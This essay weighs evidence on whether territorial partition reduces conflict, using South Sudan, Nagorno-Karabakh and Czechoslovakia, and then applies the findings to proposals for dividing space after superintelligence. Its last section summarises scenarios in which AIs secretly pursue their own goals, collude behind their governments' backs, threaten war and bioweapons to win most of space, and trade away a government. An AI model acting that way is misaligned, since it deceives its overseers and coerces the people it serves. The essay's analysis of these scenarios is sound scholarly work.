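Oil connected Sudan and South Sudan even more tightly than the ports connected Ethiopia and Eritrea. South Sudan got about three-quarters of the oil, and Sudan kept the pipelines to the sea. Sudan demanded transit fees of up to $36 a barrel, many times what South Sudan was offering. In January 2012 South Sudan shut down its oil production, which provided about 98% of government revenue. In April its army occupied Heglig, an oilfield on the Sudanese side, for about ten days while Sudanese aircraft bombed southern territory. The governments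 reached a deal that September. Each could ruin the other by stopping the oil, which gave them reason both to quarrel and to settle.

The worst violence came from inside South Sudan. In July 2013, President Salva Kiir dismissed his vice-president, Riek Machar. Kiir is a member of the Dinka, the largest ethnic group, and Machar is a Nuer. Fighting broke out among soldiers in the capital, Juba, that December. Government forces then killed Nuer civilians there, and the war spread across much of the country.

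Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that by April 2018 about 383,000 more people had died than would have been expected without the war in South Sudan. Around half were killed by violence, and the rest died mainly because fighting had cut them off from food and medical care. The estimate depends on a statistical model because deaths go unregistered in most of the country, but it is much better than a count of battles reported in the news.

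A power-sharing deal in 2018 brought Machar back as vice-president. In March 2025, after a Nuer militia overran an army base in the town of Nasir, the government put him under house arrest, and in September it charged him with murder and treason. His party denies the charges. Heavy fighting returned to Jonglei state in early 2026 and displaced well over 100,000 people. South Sudan has never held a national election, and in 2024 the government postponed the first one by two years, to December 2026.

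In *Academe says "no" to partition* (2018), a review of the research, Sinisa Vukovic lists several ways partition can cause violence: territorial disputes, mistreatment of minorities, a weaker economy in either state and contests for control of the new state. South Sudan and Sudan between them have had all of these. The loss of oil money helped cause the economic crisis that toppled Sudan's ruler in 2019, and a separate civil war began there in 2023. But Vukovic is wrong to say that recent studies are unanimous in finding partition a poor solution. Chapman and Roeder found the opposite, and Johnson found that some partitions work.

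By Chapman and Roeder's standard, which counts only fighting between the original parties, South Sudan's independence has gone fairly well. The armies of Sudan and South Sudan fought in 2012 but stopped within weeks. That standard leaves out South Sudan's civil war, which drove Nuer families from Juba. It is unclear, though, whether the new border caused that war. Machar had already broken away from the southern rebel leadership in 1991, and his fighters had massacred Dinka civilians in Bor. Southerners might well have fought one another in an undivided Sudan too, as they had in the 1990s.

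Independence did change what they were fighting over. It removed their common enemy and gave whoever held Juba control of a government with billions of dollars in oil revenue. This fits Fearon's argument that sorting "true" nations into states cannot secure peace, because nations are "not born but made". Opposition to Khartoum had led many Dinka and Nuer to see themselves as southerners, and they had less reason to do so after independence. Dividing South Sudan again would do little to help, because Dinka and Nuer live in many of the same states and both groups are themselves divided.

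### Nagorno-Karabakh

In the 1920s the Soviet government made Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region with an Armenian majority, an autonomous part of Azerbaijan. The region had about 190,000 people in 1989, roughly three-quarters of them Armenian. In 1988 its assembly asked to join Armenia, and communal violence began. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the violence became a full-scale war that killed some 30,000 people.

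The line in Nagorno-Karabakh was the front at the time of the ceasefire in May 1994. Armenian forces held nearly all of Karabakh and all or part of seven surrounding districts, where few Armenians had lived but which the forces considered a buffer. More than half a million Azerbaijanis fled or lost their homes in Karabakh and those districts, and hardly any stayed. The conflict also displaced most Azerbaijanis living in Armenia and most Armenians living in Azerbaijan.

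No country, not even Armenia, recognised Karabakh's independence. Otherwise, the separation met Kaufmann's original conditions unusually well. Almost nobody remained on the other group's side of the line, and the Armenians held high ground behind deep fortifications. Soldiers and villagers continued to die along the line, including about 200 people in four days of fighting in April 2016, but there was no general war for 26 years.

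Meanwhile the balance of power shifted toward Azerbaijan, which used its oil and gas income to buy weapons. In some years its military budget was bigger than Armenia's entire government budget. In September 2020 it attacked with Turkish support and large numbers of drones, and in 44 days it recovered most of the surrounding districts and part of Karabakh. About 7,000 soldiers died on the two sides. Russia then brokered a ceasefire and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers to protect the part of Karabakh that Armenians still held.

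The Russian peacekeepers were weak guarantors. Russia was tied down in Ukraine from 2022 and had growing reasons to stay on good terms with Azerbaijan. In December 2022 Azerbaijan began to block the only road from Karabakh to Armenia, which caused severe shortages. On 19 September 2023 it attacked again, and the Karabakh authorities surrendered within a day. More than 100,000 Armenians, almost the whole remaining population, left in little more than a week.

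Chapman and Roeder had used Karabakh as an example of how a ceasefire without recognition can deepen rival national claims. This is close to what happened, as Azerbaijani politicians promised for decades to retake Karabakh and hundreds of thousands of displaced people wanted to go home.

The case supports the theory of predation and the commitment problem at least as strongly. Before 2020, mediators repeatedly proposed that the Armenians return the surrounding districts in exchange for security guarantees and a later decision on Karabakh's status. The Armenians were reluctant to trade defensible land for a promise from Azerbaijan, which was growing stronger. They kept the land, but Azerbaijan later retook it. A deal in the 1990s might have left them better off, though Azerbaijan might not have honoured it. Abkhazia and Transnistria were also unrecognised, but Russian troops stayed there and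 neither Georgia nor Moldova retook them, so lack of recognition alone does not doom a de facto partition.

In August 2025 the foreign ministers of Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace agreement in Washington. Each country accepted the other's territory within the old Soviet borders, which gives Azerbaijan all of Karabakh. Their leaders also backed an American-sponsored transport route across southern Armenia to Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan separated from the rest by Armenian territory. Azerbaijan said it would sign the full treaty only after Armenia changed its constitution, which Azerbaijan interprets as a claim to Karabakh.

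The agreement followed a complete Azerbaijani victory, after which Armenia no longer had any prospect of holding the region. A supporter of separation could argue that peace became possible because no Armenians were left in Azerbaijan, but the populations had been just as separate in 1994. If the victory led to the agreement, Karabakh shows only that conquest can end a dispute, which was already clear, and few people would propose conquest as a solution.

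### Czechoslovakia

Czechoslovakia was a federation of two republics when its communist government fell in 1989. In the election of June 1992, Václav Klaus won in the Czech Republic and Vladimír Mečiar won in Slovakia. Klaus wanted rapid market reform and a strong central government, while Mečiar wanted slower reform and much more power for Slovakia. They soon concluded that separating would be easier than compromising. In November the federal parliament voted to dissolve the country at the end of the year.

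The Czech and Slovak leaders did not hold a referendum on the split. Polls in autumn 1992 found only a little over a third of either Czechs or Slovaks in favour, and a petition for a referendum collected more than a million signatures. Even the most peaceful partition on record was therefore an agreement between leaders, and O'Leary thinks that is usually the most anyone can expect. The split also falls outside his definition of partition, because the border between the republics already existed. By that definition Eritrea and South Sudan were secessions too, and Palestine is the only clear partition of the five.

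Negotiators gave federal land and buildings to the republic where they stood and split movable assets, including tanks and aircraft, two to one in favour of the Czechs, who had about twice the population. The plan to keep a common currency for at least six months failed after less than six weeks, because people expected the Slovak currency to lose value and moved their money into Czech banks. The two governments stuck stamps on the old banknotes to tell the two currencies apart until they could print new ones. They argued over a few tonnes of gold until 2000. A customs union kept most trade free of tariffs, and in 2004 both countries joined the European Union.

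About 300,000 Slovaks lived in the Czech lands, some 3% of the population, and around 50,000 Czechs lived in Slovakia. Neither group had its own territory or wanted to transfer land to the other state. The governments settled a dispute over a few border hamlets by exchanging small pieces of land. But the split harmed many Roma whose families had come from Slovakia. The new Czech citizenship law treated them as foreigners, and thousands lost the right to vote and claim benefits in the country where they lived.

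Cederman and colleagues observe that attempts to break away usually lead to violence because states defend their territory. The Czech government had no wish to do so in Slovakia, which Klaus and many other Czechs saw as an economic burden. They also expected to join Western Europe sooner without it. The commitment problem was minor because the stakes were too small for a broken promise to justify a war, and neither side had an armed movement that would have had to disarm. Czechs and Slovaks also had no history of mass killing between them to make either side expect the worst.

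This harmony was partly the result of earlier violence. Before the Second World War more than three million Germans lived in Czechoslovakia, mostly near its borders, and Hitler used them as a pretext for taking those regions in 1938. The Czechoslovak government expelled nearly all of them after the war. If they had stayed, the Czech Republic would have started with a very large German minority next to Germany, and the division of 1993 might have been far more dangerous. Slovakia did keep a Hungarian minority of about 11%, which has often quarrelled with the government over language and schooling, but there has been no insurgency.

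Czechoslovakia is good evidence that partition need not cause violence. But the Czech and Slovak governments might never have fought even without partition, as with the peaceful separations in Tir's data, so the case is almost no evidence about whether partition can stop a war.

### Why famous cases mislead

| Case | Agreed or imposed | Recognised | Minorities left | Later violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
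| Palestine | UN plan that Arab leaders rejected; war set the 1949 line | Israel widely from 1949; a Palestinian state only much later | About 150,000 Palestinians in Israel | Wars between states, uprisings and war in Gaza |
| Eritrea | Agreed | Yes | Tens of thousands on each side, mostly expelled in the war | War between the two states |
| South Sudan | Agreed after a long war | Yes | Southern allies in two Sudanese regions; southerners in the north | Civil war inside the new state, rebellion in Sudan and brief border fighting |
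| Nagorno-Karabakh | Imposed by the Armenian victory | No | Almost none | Reconquest by Azerbaijan |
| Czechoslovakia | Agreed between leaders | Yes | Small and scattered, apart from Slovakia's Hungarians | None |

Four of the five partitions in this table led to more violence, but the table can't establish how often partitions fail in general. These cases appear together because people argue about them, and people argue mostly about disasters. The division of Malaysia and Singapore in 1965 gets much less attention because so little happened afterwards.

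A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose five of twenty partitions led to war, and writers on the subject mention every war but only one in five of the quiet cases. Their readers would hear about five failures and three successes, and would conclude that partition fails more than 60% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

Choosing cases by their outcomes also makes it hard to learn why some partitions ended conflicts and others did not. To learn whether a feature matters, a researcher needs cases with and without it, chosen before looking at the results. Eritrea and South Sudan left by agreement and conflict still followed, so a researcher who studied only Czechoslovakia and other peaceful separations might give agreement too much credit. One who studied only the failures would blame the unsettled borders in Palestine, Eritrea, Sudan and Karabakh without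 checking how many peaceful countries also have them.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl complain that most studies in favour of partition rely on a few illustrative cases. They are right, but critics of partition do the same. Their own article opens with a list of failures that includes Croatia, Eritrea and Palestine. It then describes the peace in Cyprus and between Pakistan and Bangladesh as possibly "idiosyncratic", but the failures could be just as idiosyncratic.

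People are least likely to mention partitions that were seriously proposed but never happened. In 2006 and 2007, for example, American commentators and officials discussed dividing Iraq among Sunnis, Shia and Kurds, but Iraq stayed whole. The killing fell sharply over the next two years, and then Islamic State seized a third of the country in 2014. Whether partition would have prevented that war or started it sooner is guesswork, but countries like Iraq are a much better comparison for South Sudan than Czechoslovakia is.

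## Plans to divide the world among groups with different values after superintelligence

Some writers on AI expect superintelligence to give people, or the AIs themselves, whole galaxies to share out. They suggest groups with different values could divide these resources instead of fighting over them or trying to agree. These ideas are speculative, and some are forecasts that the writers don't recommend. But each would draw a line between parties that don't trust one another, so it would face many of the same problems as a territorial partition.

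### What the writers propose

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a detailed case for this kind of bargain. They doubt that people will come to agree on what makes a future good, even with superintelligent advisers, so they put more hope in trade between people who disagree. In one example, most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. The majority could build the society it wants in the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, which would give each group a future close to the best it can imagine.

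Forethought suggests that groups might gain from trading because they want different things. Some may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful parts of space. Some may care mostly about places near home, or be less willing to wait than others. Forethought also expects superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break and to find deals that human negotiators would miss.

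A division could also give groups time to work out what they want. If each group's share is safe, its members can spend decades deciding while their AIs protect it, and nobody loses out by thinking slowly.

*Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) is less specific. It lists resource allocation as one of four considerations that deserve extra weight in policy for superintelligence, along with efficiency, population and the decision-making process.

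The best-known fictional bargain is in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, the leading Chinese AI secretly has goals of its own and approaches the American AI without its government's knowledge. The two AIs divide space according to their relative power, so the American AI gets most of it. The Chinese AI does not care about China and will let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of space. To enforce the deal, the two AIs design a third, Consensus-1, and persuade both countries to replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the story "a forecast, not a recommendation".

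Humans do worse in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the same story. Two AIs with their own goals gain control of weapons in several countries, begin preparing biological weapons, and then offer a settlement. Together, the two get 75% of space. The AI representing the United States and its allies accepts the other 25%, although its side would probably win a war.

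In 2026 Kokotajlo's team also published a plan that it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. In the meantime they spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal should benefit each side even if the other cheats as hard as it can, because both countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and audit each other's data centres. The plan would give people more time to negotiate a division of the world and some practice at enforcing one, though it does not itself propose a division.

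### A share for each group or a say in one AI

A settlement could give each group its own resources, or it could give every group a say in the goals of a single AI that governs everything. AI 2027 depicts both. In the ending where the AIs divide space, each keeps its own goals, and an AI called Consensus-1 only enforces the terms. In the other ending, the American and Chinese AIs build a single successor whose goals are a compromise between theirs. Humans have no say in the compromise, and they do not survive in this ending.

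Before the deal in the first ending, the committee that controls the American AI discusses rewriting the AI's instructions to balance everyone's interests. The members can't settle whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, or whether to give each committee member's views equal weight, so they mostly avoid the question.

Giving each group its own share of resources resembles partition, while giving all groups a say in one AI resembles power sharing. Power sharing can be much more efficient. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Forethought suggests that they could create a shared society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which might nearly satisfy both groups with the same resources. If they split the resources instead, each group has only its own part to use.

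But a shared AI leaves minorities vulnerable. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that only a minority values. If the majority later changed the AI's goals, a minority without its own resources would have no protection. This is the same commitment problem that makes autonomy fragile. The groups could prevent such changes by making the goals permanent, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them.

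Groups with separate shares would still need to make some decisions jointly. AI 2027 predicts that a collective decision or a rule imposed by the government will settle questions such as who owns what in space, what rights to give digital minds (AIs or simulated brains that may have experiences), whether people may make unlimited copies of themselves, and whether they may use AI to convert their neighbours to an ideology. Drawing borders would settle only the question of ownership. Chapman and Roeder's argument that partition spares hostile groups from deciding things together would therefore apply only in part, as it does to India and Pakistan, which still have to share rivers.

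### An uneven split that suits both groups

Forethought's example works because the two groups want such different amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a home group wants comfortable human lives near Earth, and that the nearest 1% of all resources would give it almost everything it wants. An expansion group wants to create as many happy beings as possible and doesn't care where, so every extra 1% of resources is worth one more point to it. Each group scores 100 if it gets everything:

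| Outcome | Home group | Expansion group |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of every region | 90 | 50 |
| Home group gets the nearest 1%, expansion group the rest | 98 | 99 |
| War with even odds, winner takes all, at a cost of 10 points each | 40 | 40 |

Both groups prefer the uneven split to the equal one, even though the home group gives up almost half of all resources. The home group gains because it no longer has to share the one region it cares about.

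If both groups wanted as many resources as possible, one could gain only at the other's expense. They would still have reason to avoid a war, but they would disagree about every percentage point of the split. Forethought expects little gain from trade between views of this kind, even when they seem alike. For example, two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

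The number of people who always want more resources also matters. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists make up only about one in a hundred of the people who always want more. The rest might want more for themselves. An altruistic group that wanted to fill the galaxies with happy beings could therefore start with a small share and face main rivals who had no reason to sell it more.

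The home group might also happily agree to 1% and regret it a century later. People who already have everything they used to want may turn to goals that they can always advance with more resources. Forethought points out that a bargain today could satisfy many people with few resources, but the same people might be much harder to satisfy once they were very rich.

Forethought advises making sure that views which are easy to satisfy get at least a small share, since this would take very little from everyone else. That seems sensible even to someone who doubts the rest of the argument.

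### When one group objects to what the other does

The uneven split assumes that each group cares only about its own share. Suppose instead that the expansion group fills its galaxies with digital workers who are designed to enjoy serving, and the home group regards this as slavery. It loses 2 points for every 1% of resources that the expansion group uses this way:

| Outcome | Home group | Expansion group |
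|---|---|---|
| Home group gets the nearest 1%, expansion group the rest | −100 | 99 |
| Each gets half of every region | −10 | 50 |
| War with even odds, on the same terms as before | −60 | 40 |
| Home group gets the nearest 1%, and the expansion group gives up digital servants | 98 | 89 |

The home group would now rather fight than accept the uneven split. An equal split still beats war for both, because it leaves the expansion group with less to misuse. A ban on digital servants does far better, even if the expansion group loses 10 points from it. But inspectors or a guarantor would have to be inside the expansion group's territory to check that it obeys the ban. To get peace this way, the home group has to give up the principle that each side runs its own affairs.

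Such objections are likely to be common. Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Many moral views also treat suffering as more important than an equal amount of happiness, so people who hold them may think extreme suffering in a distant galaxy outweighs a pleasant life at home.

Some disagreements are less serious. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a good future must remain recognisably human with people who want radically different beings to take over. The first group might see a future run by AIs as empty even if nothing in it was cruel. A split seems more promising in this case, because people can more easily ignore a galaxy they consider empty than one full of victims.

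The United States once tried to divide land by values. In 1820 Congress drew a line across its western lands and banned slavery north of it, except in Missouri. But many northerners objected to slavery wherever it was, slaveholders demanded the return of people who had escaped to free states, and both sides competed for new territory. Congress repealed the line in 1854, and the Civil War began seven years later. Even if the line had kept the peace, it would have left millions of people enslaved.

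Forethought mentions two other cases to make a different point, that moral agreement often results from pressure. Britain pushed many countries to abolish slave trading and slavery, and the American government pushed the Mormon Church to renounce polygamy in 1890, even though the Mormons had moved more than a thousand miles to live by their own rules. These cases suggest that distance alone does little to stop people from interfering with practices they find immoral. The British case also suggests that a rule against all interference would sometimes protect wrongdoers.

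### The comparison with past partitions

American officials in AI 2027 look to nuclear arms treaties as a starting point for an agreement on AI. The comparisons with partitions in this table are inferences from the historical evidence, not claims by the writers on AI:

| Condition | A finding from the past | After superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the parties are already apart | Separating Punjab's communities in 1947 cost an enormous number of lives | Better in space, worse on Earth |
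| Who is on the wrong side, and whether they may leave | East Germany walled its people in after more than 2.5 million had left | Worse |
| Whether striking first pays | Serbia had reason to attack Croatia before it could build an army | Worse at first, unknown later |
| Who guarantees the line | Russian peacekeepers failed to protect Karabakh's Armenians in 2023 | Unknown, but could be much better |
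| Whether power shifts afterwards | Azerbaijan grew stronger and retook Karabakh | Worse at first, unknown later |
| Whether each share splits again | South Sudan had a civil war within three years of independence | Worse |
| Whether the division rewards threats | Guerrillas in Kosovo took up arms after the Bosnian Serbs had gained from violence | Worse |

#### The people inside each share

The best reason for optimism about dividing space is that it is empty. Groups could settle distant galaxies without driving anyone out, so the division could avoid the expulsions that were the worst part of India's partition.

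Earth would be much harder to divide than space. Hindus and Muslims in Punjab often lived in the same villages before partition, but people with different moral views live in the same households, and censuses don't record who is a total utilitarian. In Forethought's example, the utilitarians get everything outside the Milky Way. They would have to leave, send AIs in their place, or stay as a minority in a society designed for other people.

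Many of those who end up living under values they reject may not exist yet. Each group could have children and create billions of digital minds, none of whom agreed to the division. A dissident in East Germany could at least hope to cross the border, but someone in a distant galaxy might eventually be unable to reach anyone outside it, or even send a message, because the universe is expanding.

Cederman and his colleagues found that groups under foreign rule are more likely to rebel, which gives a prudent government some reason to treat them well. That incentive would disappear if the group in charge could design subjects who never complain. Rebellions might become rarer, but that would not be evidence that the subjects lived well. A right to leave would protect people better, but it would require a guarantor to enforce it and another group willing to take in those who left. A group that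 lost too many members might also try to close its border, as East Germany did.

Some people might not be represented. In AI 2027, the Chinese public welcomes a peace treaty without knowing that its AI has traded away the country's government. O'Leary complains that leaders agree to partitions without the consent of people near the line. His complaint would apply even more strongly if the leaders were AIs that secretly had other goals.

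#### Attack, defence and the guarantor

The risk of a first strike may be highest before any division. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments both believe that small differences in AI will soon produce large military gaps. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, and some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips for American AI. This is close to Posen's window of opportunity, since the side falling behind has reason to act before the gap grows.

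Distance might favour defenders once the groups have spread out, since an attacker would need years to reach even the nearest star and couldn't know what the defender had built in the meantime. But nobody knows whether attack or defence would be easier with the best possible technology. If attack were easier, even a generous split might not last, as in the earlier arithmetic about first strikes.

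An AI guarantor could avoid some of the weaknesses of a human one. If its designers succeed, Consensus-1 would have no competing interests like those that made Russia a weak guarantor in Karabakh. It would also run on most of the chips in both countries, so either government would have to win a civil war before it could attack the other. The two countries would replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither could gain much by backing out halfway.

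The treaty would be hard to sustain until its guarantor is ready. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, manufacturing enough new chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the treaty requires countries to shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, and intelligence agencies hope that no more than 5% is hidden. The treaty could collapse at any time, and two of the AIs remain ready to attempt a takeover if it does. Korea's armistice outlasted its limits on weapons partly because both sides could still do each other terrible damage, but two countries racing towards superintelligence might not both have that ability.

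Even after the new chips are installed, the AIs in the scenario aren't entirely sure that they have given Consensus-1 the goals they intended. People can resist a human garrison or wait for its government to change, but they might have no remedy against a superintelligent guarantor that enforced the wrong terms. Such a guarantor could prove better or more dangerous than any before it, and nobody yet knows which is more likely.

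#### Faster growth and larger shifts in power

Azerbaijan took 26 years to become strong enough to retake most of what it had lost. Power could shift much faster after superintelligence. AI 2027 suggests that an economy run entirely by robots might double in less than a year.

Suppose two shares of the world start with equal economies, one doubling every 12 months and the other every 15. After ten years, the first would be four times as large as the second. At ordinary rates, such as 3% a year against 2%, the gap after ten years would be only about 10%. With much faster growth, a slight advantage that negotiators could safely ignore today might decide a war within a few years.

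A guarantor could reduce the danger by limiting growth, as in the 2026 scenario, where a "speed limit" on AI development replaces the initial ban. The danger might also end eventually if every group's technology reached the same physical limits and stopped improving, but until then each group would have to worry about how its neighbour was developing.

The best time to agree on a division may be before anyone knows who will be ahead, when a fair rule protects everyone. Governments may miss that chance. In AI 2027, China wants an arms control treaty because it is behind, and the United States ignores its overtures because it is ahead. When the two countries' AIs later bargain, they divide space based only on their relative power, in a process closer to calculation than negotiation.

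#### New divisions inside each share

Forethought expects people who agree today to disagree more as they think further, with small initial differences growing into large ones. Some may remain human while others copy their minds into computers and alter them, and they may rely on AI advisers that were trained differently. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are most valuable, and so about what to do with every galaxy they own.

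Southern Sudanese had less reason to stay united once they no longer shared an enemy. A group that formed mainly to claim a share of space might likewise have less reason to stay united once it had that share. A second split should be easier when there are many galaxies to divide than when two factions are fighting over one capital. But a group that wants as much as possible would still lose half of what it values if it lost half its galaxies. A group could try to stay united by making its values permanent, but then it would never learn if they were wrong.

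#### Threats as a way to get more

The AIs in the 2026 scenario estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They still obtain three-quarters of space, because the opposing AI wants to avoid deaths from a war and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. The home group in the numerical example is just as vulnerable to threats. It scores 98 in peace and 40 in war, so it might give up a large part of its 1% before choosing to fight.

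Threats don't have to involve war. Forethought gives the example of a person who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Either the animal lover gives up the resources or the animals suffer. People with good values may also be less willing to make such threats, so they could end up with the fewest resources.

Fearon worried that rewarding violence with statehood would encourage later rebels. A single, final division of space might avoid this problem by leaving nobody to follow the example. But anyone who expected a division would have reason to arm beforehand, much as O'Leary thinks armed groups expel their neighbours when they expect a border. If the parties' shares depend on how much harm they can do, bargaining meant to prevent war would reward them for preparing for it.

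Forethought concludes that preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice, but is unsure whether all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. A partial answer would be to set each group's share by a rule that ignores its ability to do damage, such as its number of members on a fixed date. Stronger groups would have to agree to this while weaker groups could still harm them.

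### Whether history is a guide

There is a serious argument that none of this history applies. Past partitions divided scarce, inhabited land between frightened people who couldn't guarantee that they would keep their promises. Superintelligent AIs could divide a nearly empty universe with more than enough resources for most purposes. They might be able to inspect each other's designs, and they wouldn't necessarily be grieving relatives killed by the other side. Most importantly, if they could make unbreakable contracts, a weaker group could safely disarm, which would remove one of the main reasons for fighting. If the commitment problem explains most failed partitions, such contracts should prevent most such failures.

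This argument is strongest for the period after such contracts exist. Before then, people would have to build the guarantor while relying on ordinary governments, inspectors and promises, which are what the historical evidence covers. The contracts also depend on AIs having the goals their designers intended. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that even the more hopeful ending of AI 2027 makes optimistic technical assumptions about this.

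Abundance helps only with things that more resources can supply. There is only one Earth and one Jerusalem, no matter how many galaxies people can reach, and even the wealthy future described in AI 2027 doesn't have enough Manhattan penthouses. A group that objects to what its neighbours do might find more to object to in a larger universe.

Unbreakable contracts could also cause problems, because a perfect guarantor would enforce the negotiators' mistakes too. Ethiopia and Eritrea agreed to separate but later went to war over matters they had left unsettled, and negotiators dividing the galaxies would have to foresee much stranger disputes. The Good Friday Agreement instead left voters to decide later whether Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland.

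Plan A's emphasis on reversibility is closer to that approach. But if people can revise an agreement, the stronger side may revise it in its own favour, which brings back part of the commitment problem. A compromise would permanently fix a few terms, such as a minimum share for every group, a right to leave and a ban on threats, and leave most of space unassigned until people better understand what they want from it. Somebody would still have to stop the first group with fast enough ships from taking the unassigned space.
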